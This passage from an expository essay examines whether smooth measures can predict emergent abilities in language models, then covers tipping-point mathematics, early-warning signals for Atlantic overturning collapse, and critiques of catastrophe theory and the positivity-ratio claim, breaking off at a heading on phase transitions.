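Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, make the same objection to token edit distance. The sum of 10 and 11 is 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they have the same edit distance, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10. Lubana and colleagues argue that a smooth curve on a measure that ignores the structure of the task is weak evidence of progress in learning it. They are right that smoothness alone isn't enough, but numerical closeness isn't always a better measure than edit distance. A pupil who adds 15 and 26 and forgets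 to carry gets 31 instead of 41. The answer is off by 10, but the pupil made only one mistake, which the number of wrong digits reflects better.

The case for strict scoring is stronger when a task has many steps. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump improves gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning tasks often require every step to succeed, so the steep curve comes from the task as well as the scoring rule. Barak adds that people may not know how to break a task into predictable steps until they have solved it, in which case they can't measure the gradual improvement beforehand.

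*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task with at least an even chance of success has about ln 2/(1 − p) steps when p is close to 1. That is roughly 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small and shrinking gains in step accuracy can thus greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a single error fails the task. In the paper's experiments, however, step accuracy changed over a long task, and models sometimes corrected their mistakes. If a model with 90% step accuracy noticed every failed step and could retry it once with the same chance of success, its effective accuracy would be 99%, and its success rate on a 30-step task would rise from 4% to 74%.

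### Forecasting from smoother measures

A smooth measure would be most useful if it could predict the strict score before that score begins to rise. In 2023 Wei saw no substantial evidence that any could. The S-curves fitted since then don't fully answer whether one can. Krajewski and colleagues, for instance, used only models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, so their fits begin after the score has started to rise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 paper on selecting training data, predicts accuracy from the loss on each benchmark, but the relationship varied so much that every benchmark and dataset needed a separate curve.

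Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability assigned to the listed options, the percentage of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring by accuracy lowered it further.

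Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option 1% of its total probability, with the rest spread over all the other text it might produce. It answers correctly if the most probable wrong option has 0.5%, and incorrectly if that option has 2%. A forecast must therefore predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change too. The Brier score is continuous and had smoothed LaMDA's curves in 2023, but it did almost nothing to restore predictability here.

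*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* instead measures how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the earlier ones. The method combines ten statistics, such as the rank of the expert's token and the model's uncertainty, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, rankings of 18 models based on a combination of these proxies had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. Each combination was tested on benchmarks that weren't used to choose it.

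The sigmoid that overshot on HellaSwag came from the same project, which made similar 18-fold extrapolations on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, but the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. All the forecasts of accuracy came from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and none covered the hard reasoning benchmarks, where scores are most likely to stay near zero before they rise. Proxies partly answer Wei's question, but it remains open for the flat part of the curve.

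## Tipping points in systems with feedback

A system has feedback when its state affects its own rate of change. Water plants in a shallow lake, for example, help keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light that the plants need. A short equation shows how self-reinforcing feedback of this kind can turn a smooth change of input into a jump:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state, t is time and r is the control parameter, the outside pressure on the system. The term x is self-reinforcing because it pushes a positive state further up and a negative one further down. The term −x³ stops this growth because it outweighs x once the state is far from zero.

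The system dx/dt = r + x − x³ is at equilibrium where the right-hand side is zero, so r = x³ − x. Small disturbances from equilibrium shrink if the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is negative and grow if it is positive. At r = 0 the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1, with slopes of −2, 1 and −2. The outer two are stable, and the unstable one between them separates the starting points that lead to each.

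An equilibrium can lose stability only where the slope is zero, at x = ±1/√3, or about ±0.58. Putting these values into r = x³ − x gives r = 0.385 for the negative state and r = −0.385 for the positive one. Mathematicians call these points folds because the curve of equilibria doubles back there. There are three equilibria when r lies between the folds and one when it lies outside them.

Suppose r starts at −0.5, rises very slowly to 0.5 and then falls again:

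| r | Resting state as r rises | Resting state as r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

As r increases, the state rises gradually from −1.19 to −0.58. At r = 0.385, its equilibrium meets the unstable one and both disappear, so the state moves to the only remaining equilibrium, at 1.15. When r decreases again, the state stays on the upper branch until r reaches −0.385, where it drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Because of this hysteresis, the resting state for any r between −0.385 and 0.385 depends on the system's history as well as on r.

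Without the feedback term, the equation would be dx/dt = r − x³, which has a single equilibrium at the cube root of r and no jumps. Halving the feedback term moves the folds inward to r = ±0.136, and they merge at a point called a cusp when the term reaches zero. Feedback can therefore create a tipping point only if it is strong enough to outweigh whatever opposes it.

### Close to the fold

At a fold, both the rate of change and its slope in x are zero. The simplest terms that remain nearby are a constant, proportional to the distance of r from the fold, and a square. If r and x are measured from the fold and rescaled, this gives

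dx/dt = r + x²,

the normal form of the saddle-node bifurcation. It is the tipping equation from the first section with the sign of x reversed. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, derive it by the same expansion for a general system with one state variable. The derivation explains why a lake and an ocean current might behave alike near a fold, but it says nothing about how they behave far from one.

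The recovery rate is 2√(−r), which falls to zero at the fold, r = 0, where the stable and unstable equilibria meet. Because of the square root, most of this critical slowing down happens late in the approach to the fold. At r = −0.5, halfway from r = −1 to the fold, the recovery rate is still 71% of its value at r = −1.

The slow passage just past the fold, which takes about π/√r in the normal form, also occurs in the original equation. At r = 0.395, which is 0.01 past the fold, the passage takes about 24 time units. At r = 0, a disturbance loses most of its size in half a time unit.

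### Bifurcations without a jump, and jumps without a bifurcation

Equilibria can also change stability without any jump. In a transcritical bifurcation, such as

dx/dt = rx − x²,

the equilibria at x = 0 and x = r cross at r = 0 and exchange stability. If x is a quantity that can't be negative, such as a population, it rests at zero for negative r and then rises in proportion to r. In a pitchfork bifurcation, dx/dt = rx − x³, the zero state gives way to two new ones at ±√r. These grow steeply at first but still start from zero. If the cubic term has the opposite sign, it reinforces growth instead of limiting it, and the pitchfork does produce a jump.

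In all these cases, recovery slows to a standstill at the bifurcation, so critical slowing down is not evidence that a jump is coming. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) raise this point in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* when discussing an earlier experiment in which water fleas died out as conditions worsened. The warning signals appeared, but the transition was probably transcritical, so the population would have declined to zero without a sudden collapse.

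Noise can push a system past the unstable equilibrium while both states still exist. Near a saddle-node, the average time before this happens is approximately (π/√|r|)·exp(8|r|^(3/2)/(3σ²)), where σ is the noise strength. If time is in years and σ² = 0.3, a value used by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, the average is about 340,000 years at r = −1.2, 2,000 years at r = −0.8 and 47 years at r = −0.4. A noisy system that approaches a saddle-node slowly will therefore usually tip before reaching it.

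Tipping caused by the speed of change, which Ashwin and colleagues described, also has a simple example. Let an input λ shift the equilibria sideways without altering their stability:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1.

In the system dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1, every fixed λ has a stable equilibrium with a recovery rate of 2. If λ rises at a constant speed v, the variable y = x + λ follows dy/dt = y² − 1 + v, which is the saddle-node equation dy/dt = r + y² with r = v − 1. When v is below 1, the state follows the moving equilibrium at a constant distance. Once v exceeds 1, y grows without bound, even though no fixed value of λ would cause the system to tip.

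### Slower recovery as a warning

Researchers can seldom measure a recovery rate directly, so they infer it from random fluctuations. Near a stable equilibrium, a system with recovery rate α and noise strength σ fluctuates with variance σ²/(2α), and the correlation between its states at times Δt apart is exp(−αΔt). If α falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.82. Rising variance and autocorrelation are the standard early-warning signals.

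Slow recovery also makes these signals harder to measure, because successive readings are more alike and each adds less information. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, the relative error of a variance estimated over a period T is about √(2/(αT)), where α is the recovery rate. For T = 50, the error is about 14% when α is 2 and 45% when α is 0.2.

The same paper calculates when a warning would be usable in a system that approaches a fold over 133 years, starting from r = −2.7 with the noise described above. With 50-year windows, the rise in variance becomes detectable at about r = −1.2. By r = −0.4, the expected wait for noise to tip the system is shorter than the window. At this speed, the warning is useful from roughly 60 to 20 years before the fold. A rise in autocorrelation is harder to detect, requiring a window of about 75 years at r = −1.2.

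### Yeast populations and a whole lake

Dai and colleagues tested the theory on a system whose fold they had located by experiment. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours release, and growth per cell is about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each culture, such as 1 part in 750, to fresh medium, which acts like a death rate. At dilution factors from 500 to 1,600, cultures that started above a critical density survived and those that started below it died out. The team repeated this at eight dilution factors to trace how the stable and unstable densities approached each other.

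They then held at least 46 replicate populations at each setting and followed their fluctuations for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and its ratio to the mean rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time, over which a population's fluctuations stay correlated, grew from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, another proposed signal, showed no systematic change. A one-day salt shock killed populations at high dilution factors, while those at low dilution factors recovered. These results are strong evidence that the theory works near a real fold, but weaker evidence that it is useful for forecasting, because the signals came from dozens of replicates under fixed conditions and a forecaster usually has one record of a changing system.

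The best-known field test is the whole-lake experiment mentioned earlier, which Carpenter, Cole and colleagues reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). One lake held many small fish and 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on them. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and two groups of 15 in 2009. These additions set off breeding that produced about 1,280 young bass. As the small fish declined, predators came to dominate the food web, and by August 2010 it resembled that of a neighbouring lake the team had left alone.

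The researchers measured chlorophyll, a gauge of algae, every day in both lakes and computed the indicators over 28-day windows. In the altered lake, variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate was close to zero for several weeks in each year. The comparison lake makes weather an unlikely cause of these signals, but the experiment involved only one altered lake, and Carpenter and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism of the transition. The warnings appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so the experiment shows that the indicators can detect a change under way, but it does not show that the lake passed a fold.

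### The false-alarm problem

Many other tests of early-warning signals start with a known collapse in the historical record and look for signals before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this can mislead. They simulated populations that were stable above a threshold and bound to collapse below it. They kept every parameter constant, so no population was approaching a bifurcation, but 266 of 1,000 eventually collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in the records just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

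Chance collapses can cause false alarms because the stable state keeps pulling the population back, so it can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Successive values in such a run are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the mean, which raises the variance. Neither increase comes from slower recovery. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted a model of an approaching saddle-node, it raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, although they warn that this method isn't immune to the bias. Replicated experiments such as the yeast study avoid the bias because they don't select cases by outcome.

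It is a fallacy to confuse the probability of a signal before a collapse with the probability of a collapse after a signal. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 systems are approaching a fold, and that the signal appears in 80% of these and in 20% of the rest. There will be 16 true alarms and 196 false ones, so a system that shows the signal has less than an 8% chance of being near a fold. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning to honey bees. In its final test, the signals did not separate colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. Some false alarms are systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) point out in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that whole classes of systems always produce warning signals without ever having a critical transition.

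### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. It also carries salt, which makes the northern water denser and helps it sink. Fresh water from rain or melting ice dilutes the salt and weakens the sinking, so less salt arrives from the south. In simple models this feedback produces two stable states, one with strong circulation and the other with weak or no circulation.

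Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average change. The variance and autocorrelation had both risen above their earlier range. They then assumed that the circulation was stable until 1924 and that the control parameter has since moved at a constant rate towards a saddle-node bifurcation. Their best fit puts the bifurcation in 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

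These figures are corrected. ScienceBlog reported the original range as 2025 to 2095. In *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) attribute an eight-year shift in the estimate to an error in their code. Changing the temperature record shifts the estimate far more. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a linear system that has only one equilibrium and cannot tip. The method gave a finite tipping date for every record. It assumes that a fold lies ahead and estimates only when the system will reach it, so a predicted date is not evidence that the fold exists.

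Their other objections concern the Atlantic itself. The normal form applies near a fold, and nobody knows whether the circulation is near one. In the fitted model, a disturbance fades in about four months, whereas in climate simulations the circulation varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. The variance in the temperature dataset also rises partly because of how its compilers filled gaps in the early records. With other datasets and temperature proxies, the estimated date ranged from this century to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases the method gave no date. The saddle-node model also fitted artificial data from a different ocean model about as well, so a good statistical fit doesn't settle the matter.

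These calculations predate the correction, so the exact years might change, but the objection to the assumptions would not. Ben-Yami and colleagues do accept that recovery has slowed in temperature records linked to the AMOC. They think this shows that the system has become less stable, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a date.

Climate model studies differ on how much warning to expect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years' warning in one model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) drew 50,000 collapses from a large set of simulations and found that the standard indicators had no skill 200 years ahead.

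Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation would collapse at all under realistic conditions. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that a weakened AMOC survived extreme greenhouse-gas or freshwater forcing in all 34 climate models they examined, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, ran another model to 2300 with very high emissions and heavy melting in Greenland. The flow fell to about 3.5 million cubic metres per second, weak enough to meet some definitions of collapse, but it declined in proportion to cumulative emissions rather than abruptly.

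In a third study, by researchers at Utrecht University, the outcome depended on the speed of warming. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), the circulation stayed stable at 5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at around 2 °C when it rose by 2.5, which is close to today's rate. These results come from two runs of one model, but if the real ocean behaves the same way, it has no single critical temperature, and researchers using a method that assumes a slow approach to a fold could look for the wrong threshold.

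The newest broad assessment comes from a workshop of 61 experts in June 2026. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms and that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether the AMOC has already weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could tip it. They also questioned a common kind of evidence for two stable states, simulations that add large amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic, because warming by carbon dioxide may weaken the circulation through a different mechanism.

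### What a claim of a fold requires

Anyone who claims that a system has a fold should be able to name the state variable and the input that drives it. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* requires both to have a demonstrated link to the system's dominant feedbacks. Yeast density meets this standard. Subpolar Atlantic temperature is more doubtful because it also responds to the atmosphere. Ben-Yami and colleagues also note that the slowing recovery might come from the subpolar currents, which could have their own tipping point.

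The strength of the feedback also has to be measured, because weak feedback bends the curve of equilibria without folding it. Dai and colleagues measured how fast yeast grew at low and high densities, and a simple model based on those two growth phases reproduced the fold they had mapped. No comparable measurement exists for the lake experiment.

The most direct evidence of a fold is two stable states under the same conditions, as when yeast cultures at one dilution factor survive or die depending on their starting density. A loop in a graph of state against input is not enough, because any system that responds slowly will trace one. The equation dx/dt = r − x has a single equilibrium and no fold. If r rises and later falls at speed v, x lags r by v in each direction, so the two paths are 2v apart. A sweep ten times slower makes this gap ten times smaller. By contrast, with dx/dt = r + x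 − x³ and no noise, the two jumps remain at least 0.77 apart in r however slow the sweep.

Mehling and colleagues ran a version of this test by returning carbon dioxide in their model to its 2015 level. The circulation lagged at first, but within 50 years of carbon dioxide stabilising it had recovered to about 20 million cubic metres per second, whether or not meltwater had been added earlier. Over centuries, the gap in that model was a delay, but the simulations were too short to rule out hysteresis over thousands of years.

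## Catastrophe theory and the misuse of threshold models

In the feedback equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, both the outside pressure r and the strength of the feedback term can be varied. In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom asked what kinds of sudden change are possible in general when a few such quantities vary smoothly. His answer was a theorem that became the core of catastrophe theory, in which a "catastrophe" is any sudden change of state. Mathematicians still accept the theorem, but many of the models it inspired in psychology, politics and economics had little evidence to support them.

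### Thom's theorem

The theorem applies to systems that settle at a local minimum of some smooth function V, the potential, whose shape depends on the control parameters. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, a paper on a toy with a disc and rubber bands, gives the conditions. The system must lose energy so fast that its motion on the way to a minimum doesn't matter, and there must be at most four control parameters. Sudden changes can then take only seven forms, leaving aside any form that an arbitrarily small alteration of the potential would destroy. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman, who gave the theory its name, lists the seven in a 1976 article for *Scientific American*. Apart from the letters and signs of the controls, they are:

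| Form | Controls | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 + ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 + ax³/3 + bx²/2 + cx |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 + ax⁴/4 + bx³/3 + cx²/2 + dx |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + c(x² + y²) |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

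Robbin (2013) states in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* that, with two controls, a smooth change of variables turns a "generic" potential near any equilibrium into an ordinary valley or peak, a fold or a cusp. This holds however many state variables the system has, because all but one of them contribute only squared terms, which cause no sudden jumps. Generic potentials are typical in the sense that every other potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it. The pitchfork bifurcation is not on the list because it needs perfect symmetry, and the slightest bias turns it into a smooth path with a separate fold.

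The list of forms is short only when there are few controls. According to Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, there are eleven forms with five controls and infinitely many with more.

### Gradual and sudden change on one surface

For the cusp, V = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx, the equilibria lie where the slope of V is zero, so x³ + ax + b = 0. A minimum can vanish only where the curvature is also zero, so 3x² + a = 0. The second equation gives a = −3x², and the first then gives b = 2x³. Eliminating x leaves

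4a³ + 27b² = 0.

This equation describes two fold lines that meet in a sharp point at a = b = 0. V has two minima between the lines and one outside them. The earlier feedback equation is the slice a = −1, with b = −r.

Suppose b rises slowly from −3 to 3. If a = 1, the state falls smoothly from 1.21 to −1.21. If a = −3, it falls smoothly from 2.10 to 1 as b reaches 2, then jumps to −2. When b decreases again, the state jumps back only at b = −2. The system can also get from the upper state to the lower one without a jump. Starting at a = −3 and b = −3, an experimenter raises a to 1, raises b to 3 and then returns a to −3. This path goes around the cusp point and avoids the region between the fold lines.

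The jump has height √(−3a), and the forward and backward jumps occur at values of b that are 4(−a/3)^(3/2) apart. Changing a from −3 to −0.03 makes the jump ten times smaller but the gap between those values a thousand times smaller, from 4 to 0.004. Near the cusp point, a system can therefore jump visibly even though its hysteresis is too small to detect.

### Zeeman's dogs

The most familiar application, from Zeeman's 1976 article *Catastrophe Theory*, concerns aggression in dogs, with rage and fear as the control parameters. Following the animal behaviourist Konrad Lorenz, Zeeman proposes to measure rage by how far a dog opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and fear by how far it flattens its ears. The state variable is behaviour, on a scale that runs from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. Likelihood replaces energy, so the dog settles on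 a locally most likely behaviour instead of a minimum of V.

A dog that is only angry attacks, and one that is only frightened flees. One that is both may do either, but is unlikely to stay neutral. Zeeman infers a cusp from these two peaks in likelihood. Raising both emotions together makes the parameter a negative, while the balance between them acts as the parameter b. An attacking dog that grows more fearful keeps attacking until it reaches a fold line, then suddenly flees. A cowering dog that grows angrier attacks only when it reaches the other fold line. If both emotions rise together from a neutral mood, a tiny difference between them can decide the outcome.

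Zeeman gives no ear angles, counts of attacks or estimate of where the fold lines lie. The claimed fit is based on a resemblance between familiar dog behaviour and five features of the cusp: two modes, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle and divergence from similar starting points. Zeeman uses the same surface to model quarrels, self-pity, wars and stock-market crashes, and the butterfly catastrophe to model anorexia.

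He does call the behavioural models phenomenological and says they can't yet explain the behaviour. But elsewhere in the article he writes that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe," which drops the theorem's conditions. The tipping that Ashwin and colleagues described is a counterexample, because a fast-moving input causes it without any equilibrium vanishing or losing stability. Publicity for the theory went further, with a 1977 lecture announcement calling it the most important development in mathematics since calculus, according to a reviewer quoted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*.

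### The case against the behavioural models

The main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) is a war model by Isnard and Zeeman. In the version that Zeeman outlines, threat and cost control a nation's policy, which ranges from surrender to attack. Sussmann and Zahler argued that the catastrophes in such models only restate that discontinuities exist. Sussmann had declared a "Popperian" view of science in an earlier critical study, *Catastrophe Theory*. This view expects a theory to make predictions that could prove false.

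Nobody had shown that a dog's brain has a potential. A system with a potential V always moves downhill on V until it stops, so it can never cycle. This is a strong restriction when there are several state variables, although any smooth equation dx/dt = f(x) in one variable has a potential. Zeeman admits that brain rhythms are cycles and that the rules for jumps between cycles were unknown. He suggests that simpler equilibria might govern mood in the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion, but gives no measurements to support this. *Continuous models*, an exposition of the method, openly assumes that a suitable model exists and draws conclusions without knowing what it is. That may help to find hypotheses, but it can't confirm them. Jeffrey (2023), in *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs*, later partly relaxed the requirement for a potential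 by looking for points similar to catastrophes in a restricted class of more general systems.

Without measured variables, the model also makes no numerical prediction. Suppose that a = 3 − (rage + fear) and b = k·(fear − rage), with rage fixed at 4. If k = 5, the dog breaks off its attack when fear reaches about 5.2, but if k = 1, no amount of fear will make it flee. The two models are equivalent under Thom's theorem because a smooth change of variables turns one into the other. The theorem is also local, so it describes V only near the cusp point and guarantees nothing about states as far apart as attack and flight.

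The qualitative fit is weak evidence because Zeeman built the two modes into the model rather than predicting them. Hysteresis would be a better test, and it can be measured in another of his examples. He predicts that a fish fleeing a large intruder will turn to defend its nest at a point closer to the nest than where it gives up when chasing the intruder away. Sussmann and Zahler were right that the models lacked support, but at least some of the models made predictions beyond the existence of discontinuities.

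### The defence, and the uses that held up

Defenders answered partly by attacking the critics' accuracy. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, cites letters that pointed out many errors and misquotations in a 1977 *Nature* article by Zahler and Sussmann. He adds that the two had overlooked follow-up papers on protein unfolding that already dealt with their legitimate objections. These corrections matter for those cases, but the measurements of dogs were still missing. Isnard and Zeeman had called their own examples modest, and Zeeman wrote that only experiments could establish the method's worth. *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, a later defence, concedes that practical results are limited and rests its case largely on the theory's philosophical implications.

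The mathematician Ian Stewart compared the uses of catastrophe theory in physics and social science in an overview published in *Catastrophe Theory*, a report for the US Navy (Johnson and Lacher, 1983). Physicists deduce a catastrophe from equations they already have, whereas social scientists usually hypothesise one from observed behaviour. Stewart judged the physical methods sound and most of the social models speculative, but he attributed the difference to history and saw no reason why the social models could not be tested.

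Structural buckling shows what deduction adds. Take two rigid rods of length 1, end to end, with a spring of stiffness k at the joint. A force P compresses them lengthwise, and a small load F pushes down on the joint. If each rod tilts upward by a small angle θ, the energy is approximately

V = (2k − P)θ² + Pθ⁴/12 + Fθ.

This is a cusp in which compression sets a and the load sets b. The rods buckle when the compression P exceeds 2k. If they buckle upward, a large enough load snaps them down. The load needed is about 0.004k when P is 1% above 2k, and about 0.030k, or eight times as much, when P is 4% above 2k. An engineer can measure k beforehand and check both predictions.

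Optics also has its own potential. Light follows paths whose travel time is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path barely alter it. Robbin uses a simplified version in which V is the distance from a point (a, b) to position u on a curve. Rays reach the point from positions where ∂V/∂u = 0, and they bunch into a bright line called a caustic where ∂²V/∂u² = 0 as well. The same two conditions gave the fold lines, which is why a cusp of light can appear on a cup of coffee. Zeeman reports that the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic forms to predict new features of caustics and fluid flow, and confirmed them by experiment.

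Even a correct potential doesn't determine when a system jumps. The rods stay in their minimum until it disappears, but water normally boils when the two minima of its potential are equally deep, which removes the hysteresis. As Rosser points out, a modeller has to add an assumption about how the system moves between equilibria.

### Fitting the cusp to noisy data

Johnson and Lacher found in 1983 that hardly anyone had studied the statistics of catastrophes. Since then, researchers have usually added noise of strength σ to the cusp model. Over a long time, the probability density of the state x is proportional to exp(−2V(x)/σ²), with peaks at the minima of V. Researchers write a and b as weighted sums of measured variables, choose the weights that make the data most probable, and compare the fit with that of a straight line or an S-curve.

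The evidence can be weak. At a = −1, b = 0 and σ² = 1, the density at each peak is only 1.65 times the density midway between them. Two peaks may come from a mixture of two kinds of people, none of whom ever jumps. The choice of scale can also produce them. If ability in log-odds follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, converting it to probability of success produces two peaks, near 2% and 98%. Thom's theorem allows such a change of scale, but the change can alter the result of a statistical test based on the number of peaks.

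Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames much of the hostility to catastrophe theory on simplistic applications not designed for statistical testing, and proposes models with explicit randomness instead. Rosser goes further and argues that economists rejected too much of the theory. He accepts that the fad brought exaggerated claims and some inappropriate applications, but thinks most of the economic examples he lists were reasonable. He notes that the theory had almost vanished from leading economics journals, though its standing among mathematicians fell much less.

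The mathematicians' opinion supports the theorem more than it supports any model of a market. Zeeman's stock-market model, for instance, was vague about one of its two control variables, which he said "might be related" to the share of stock held by speculators. Rosser's case is stronger where economists can derive a catastrophe from existing theory. He cites Gérard Debreu's 1970 work on general equilibrium (the theory of how all markets clear together), which identified critical economies where slow changes in conditions can shift the equilibrium abruptly.

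### The critical positivity ratio

Two psychologists later made a similar leap from equations to people, though their threshold claim was unrelated to Thom's theorem. In 2005 Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada wrote in *American Psychologist* that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They took these limits from the Lorenz equations, a deliberately simplified model of convection in a fluid.

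The lower limit follows from the constants of that model. Steady convection in the Lorenz equations loses stability when the control parameter r reaches

r = s(s + β + 3)/(s − β − 1),

where s and β are constants describing the fluid and the shape of its circulation. With Lorenz's illustrative values, s = 10 and β = 8/3, this gives r = 24.74. Fredrickson and Losada converted r into an emotional ratio with the formula (r − 17)/β, which gives 2.9013. Changing β to 2 would give 2.21, and changing it to 3 would give 3.22. They offered no psychological reason for using 8/3.

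Nick Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman described these failings in the same journal in 2013. They also objected that the data did not meet basic requirements for using differential equations, such as variables that change smoothly over time. By early 2014 psychologists had cited the original paper more than 320 times, although a Finnish group had questioned the modelling in 2008. Fredrickson accepted that the modelling was questionable but maintained that a high ratio is beneficial, and the journal withdrew the modelling and both limits. Her remaining claim may be true, but a benefit that rises with the ratio could follow a smooth trend, so it is not evidence of a threshold.

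### Checks for a threshold model

The first thing to check is where the equation came from. The equation for the energy of the buckling rods follows from mechanics, while Fredrickson and Losada borrowed theirs from a different subject. A borrowed equation can be a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs its own evidence. Its constants also need a source, and anyone can vary them to see how far the threshold moves.

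Johnson and Lacher wanted funders to support a social-science project only if it named its variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables it would measure and how. They also warned against unsound appeals to Thom's theorem and against proposals that promised to explain complex phenomena with little effort. The dog model names its variables and suggests how to measure two of them, so it might have met their standard for a proposal, but it was not a finding because nobody had taken the measurements.

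Once data are available, the model should predict something its author did not use to build it, such as the distance between the forward and backward jumps. It should also predict new observations better than a smooth curve of similar flexibility, and the result should not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A reported threshold also needs a margin of error, and giving a ratio of human emotions to four decimal places should have raised doubts about its precision.

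## Phase transitions with and without a jump

A phase transition in the strict sense exists only in the limit of infinite size, because a finite system's partition function Z, the sum over its arrangements, is always smooth. A system with only two competing states shows how infinite size changes this.

Suppose a system of N parts can be in state A or state B, and let a and b be the cost per part of each, a number that combines its energy with how many arrangements produce it. Then Z = e^(−Na) + e^(−Nb), and the probability of finding the system in B is

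1/(1 + e^(−N(a − b))).

This is a logistic curve whose steepness is N. If b is 0.01 lower than a, the probability of B is 73% for a hundred parts and 99.995% for a thousand. In the limit of infinite N, the system always takes the state with the lower value, so the probability of B jumps from 0 to 1 where a = b, even if a and b vary smoothly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general form. The cost function stays smooth, and the break comes from selecting its lowest minimum.

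Infinite size alone does not guarantee a phase transition. Kadanoff recounts that Ernest Ising, who studied the model magnet described earlier, found none in a line of spins, even an infinite one. Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths later proved that a two-dimensional sheet of spins does have a phase transition.

### Landau's two cases

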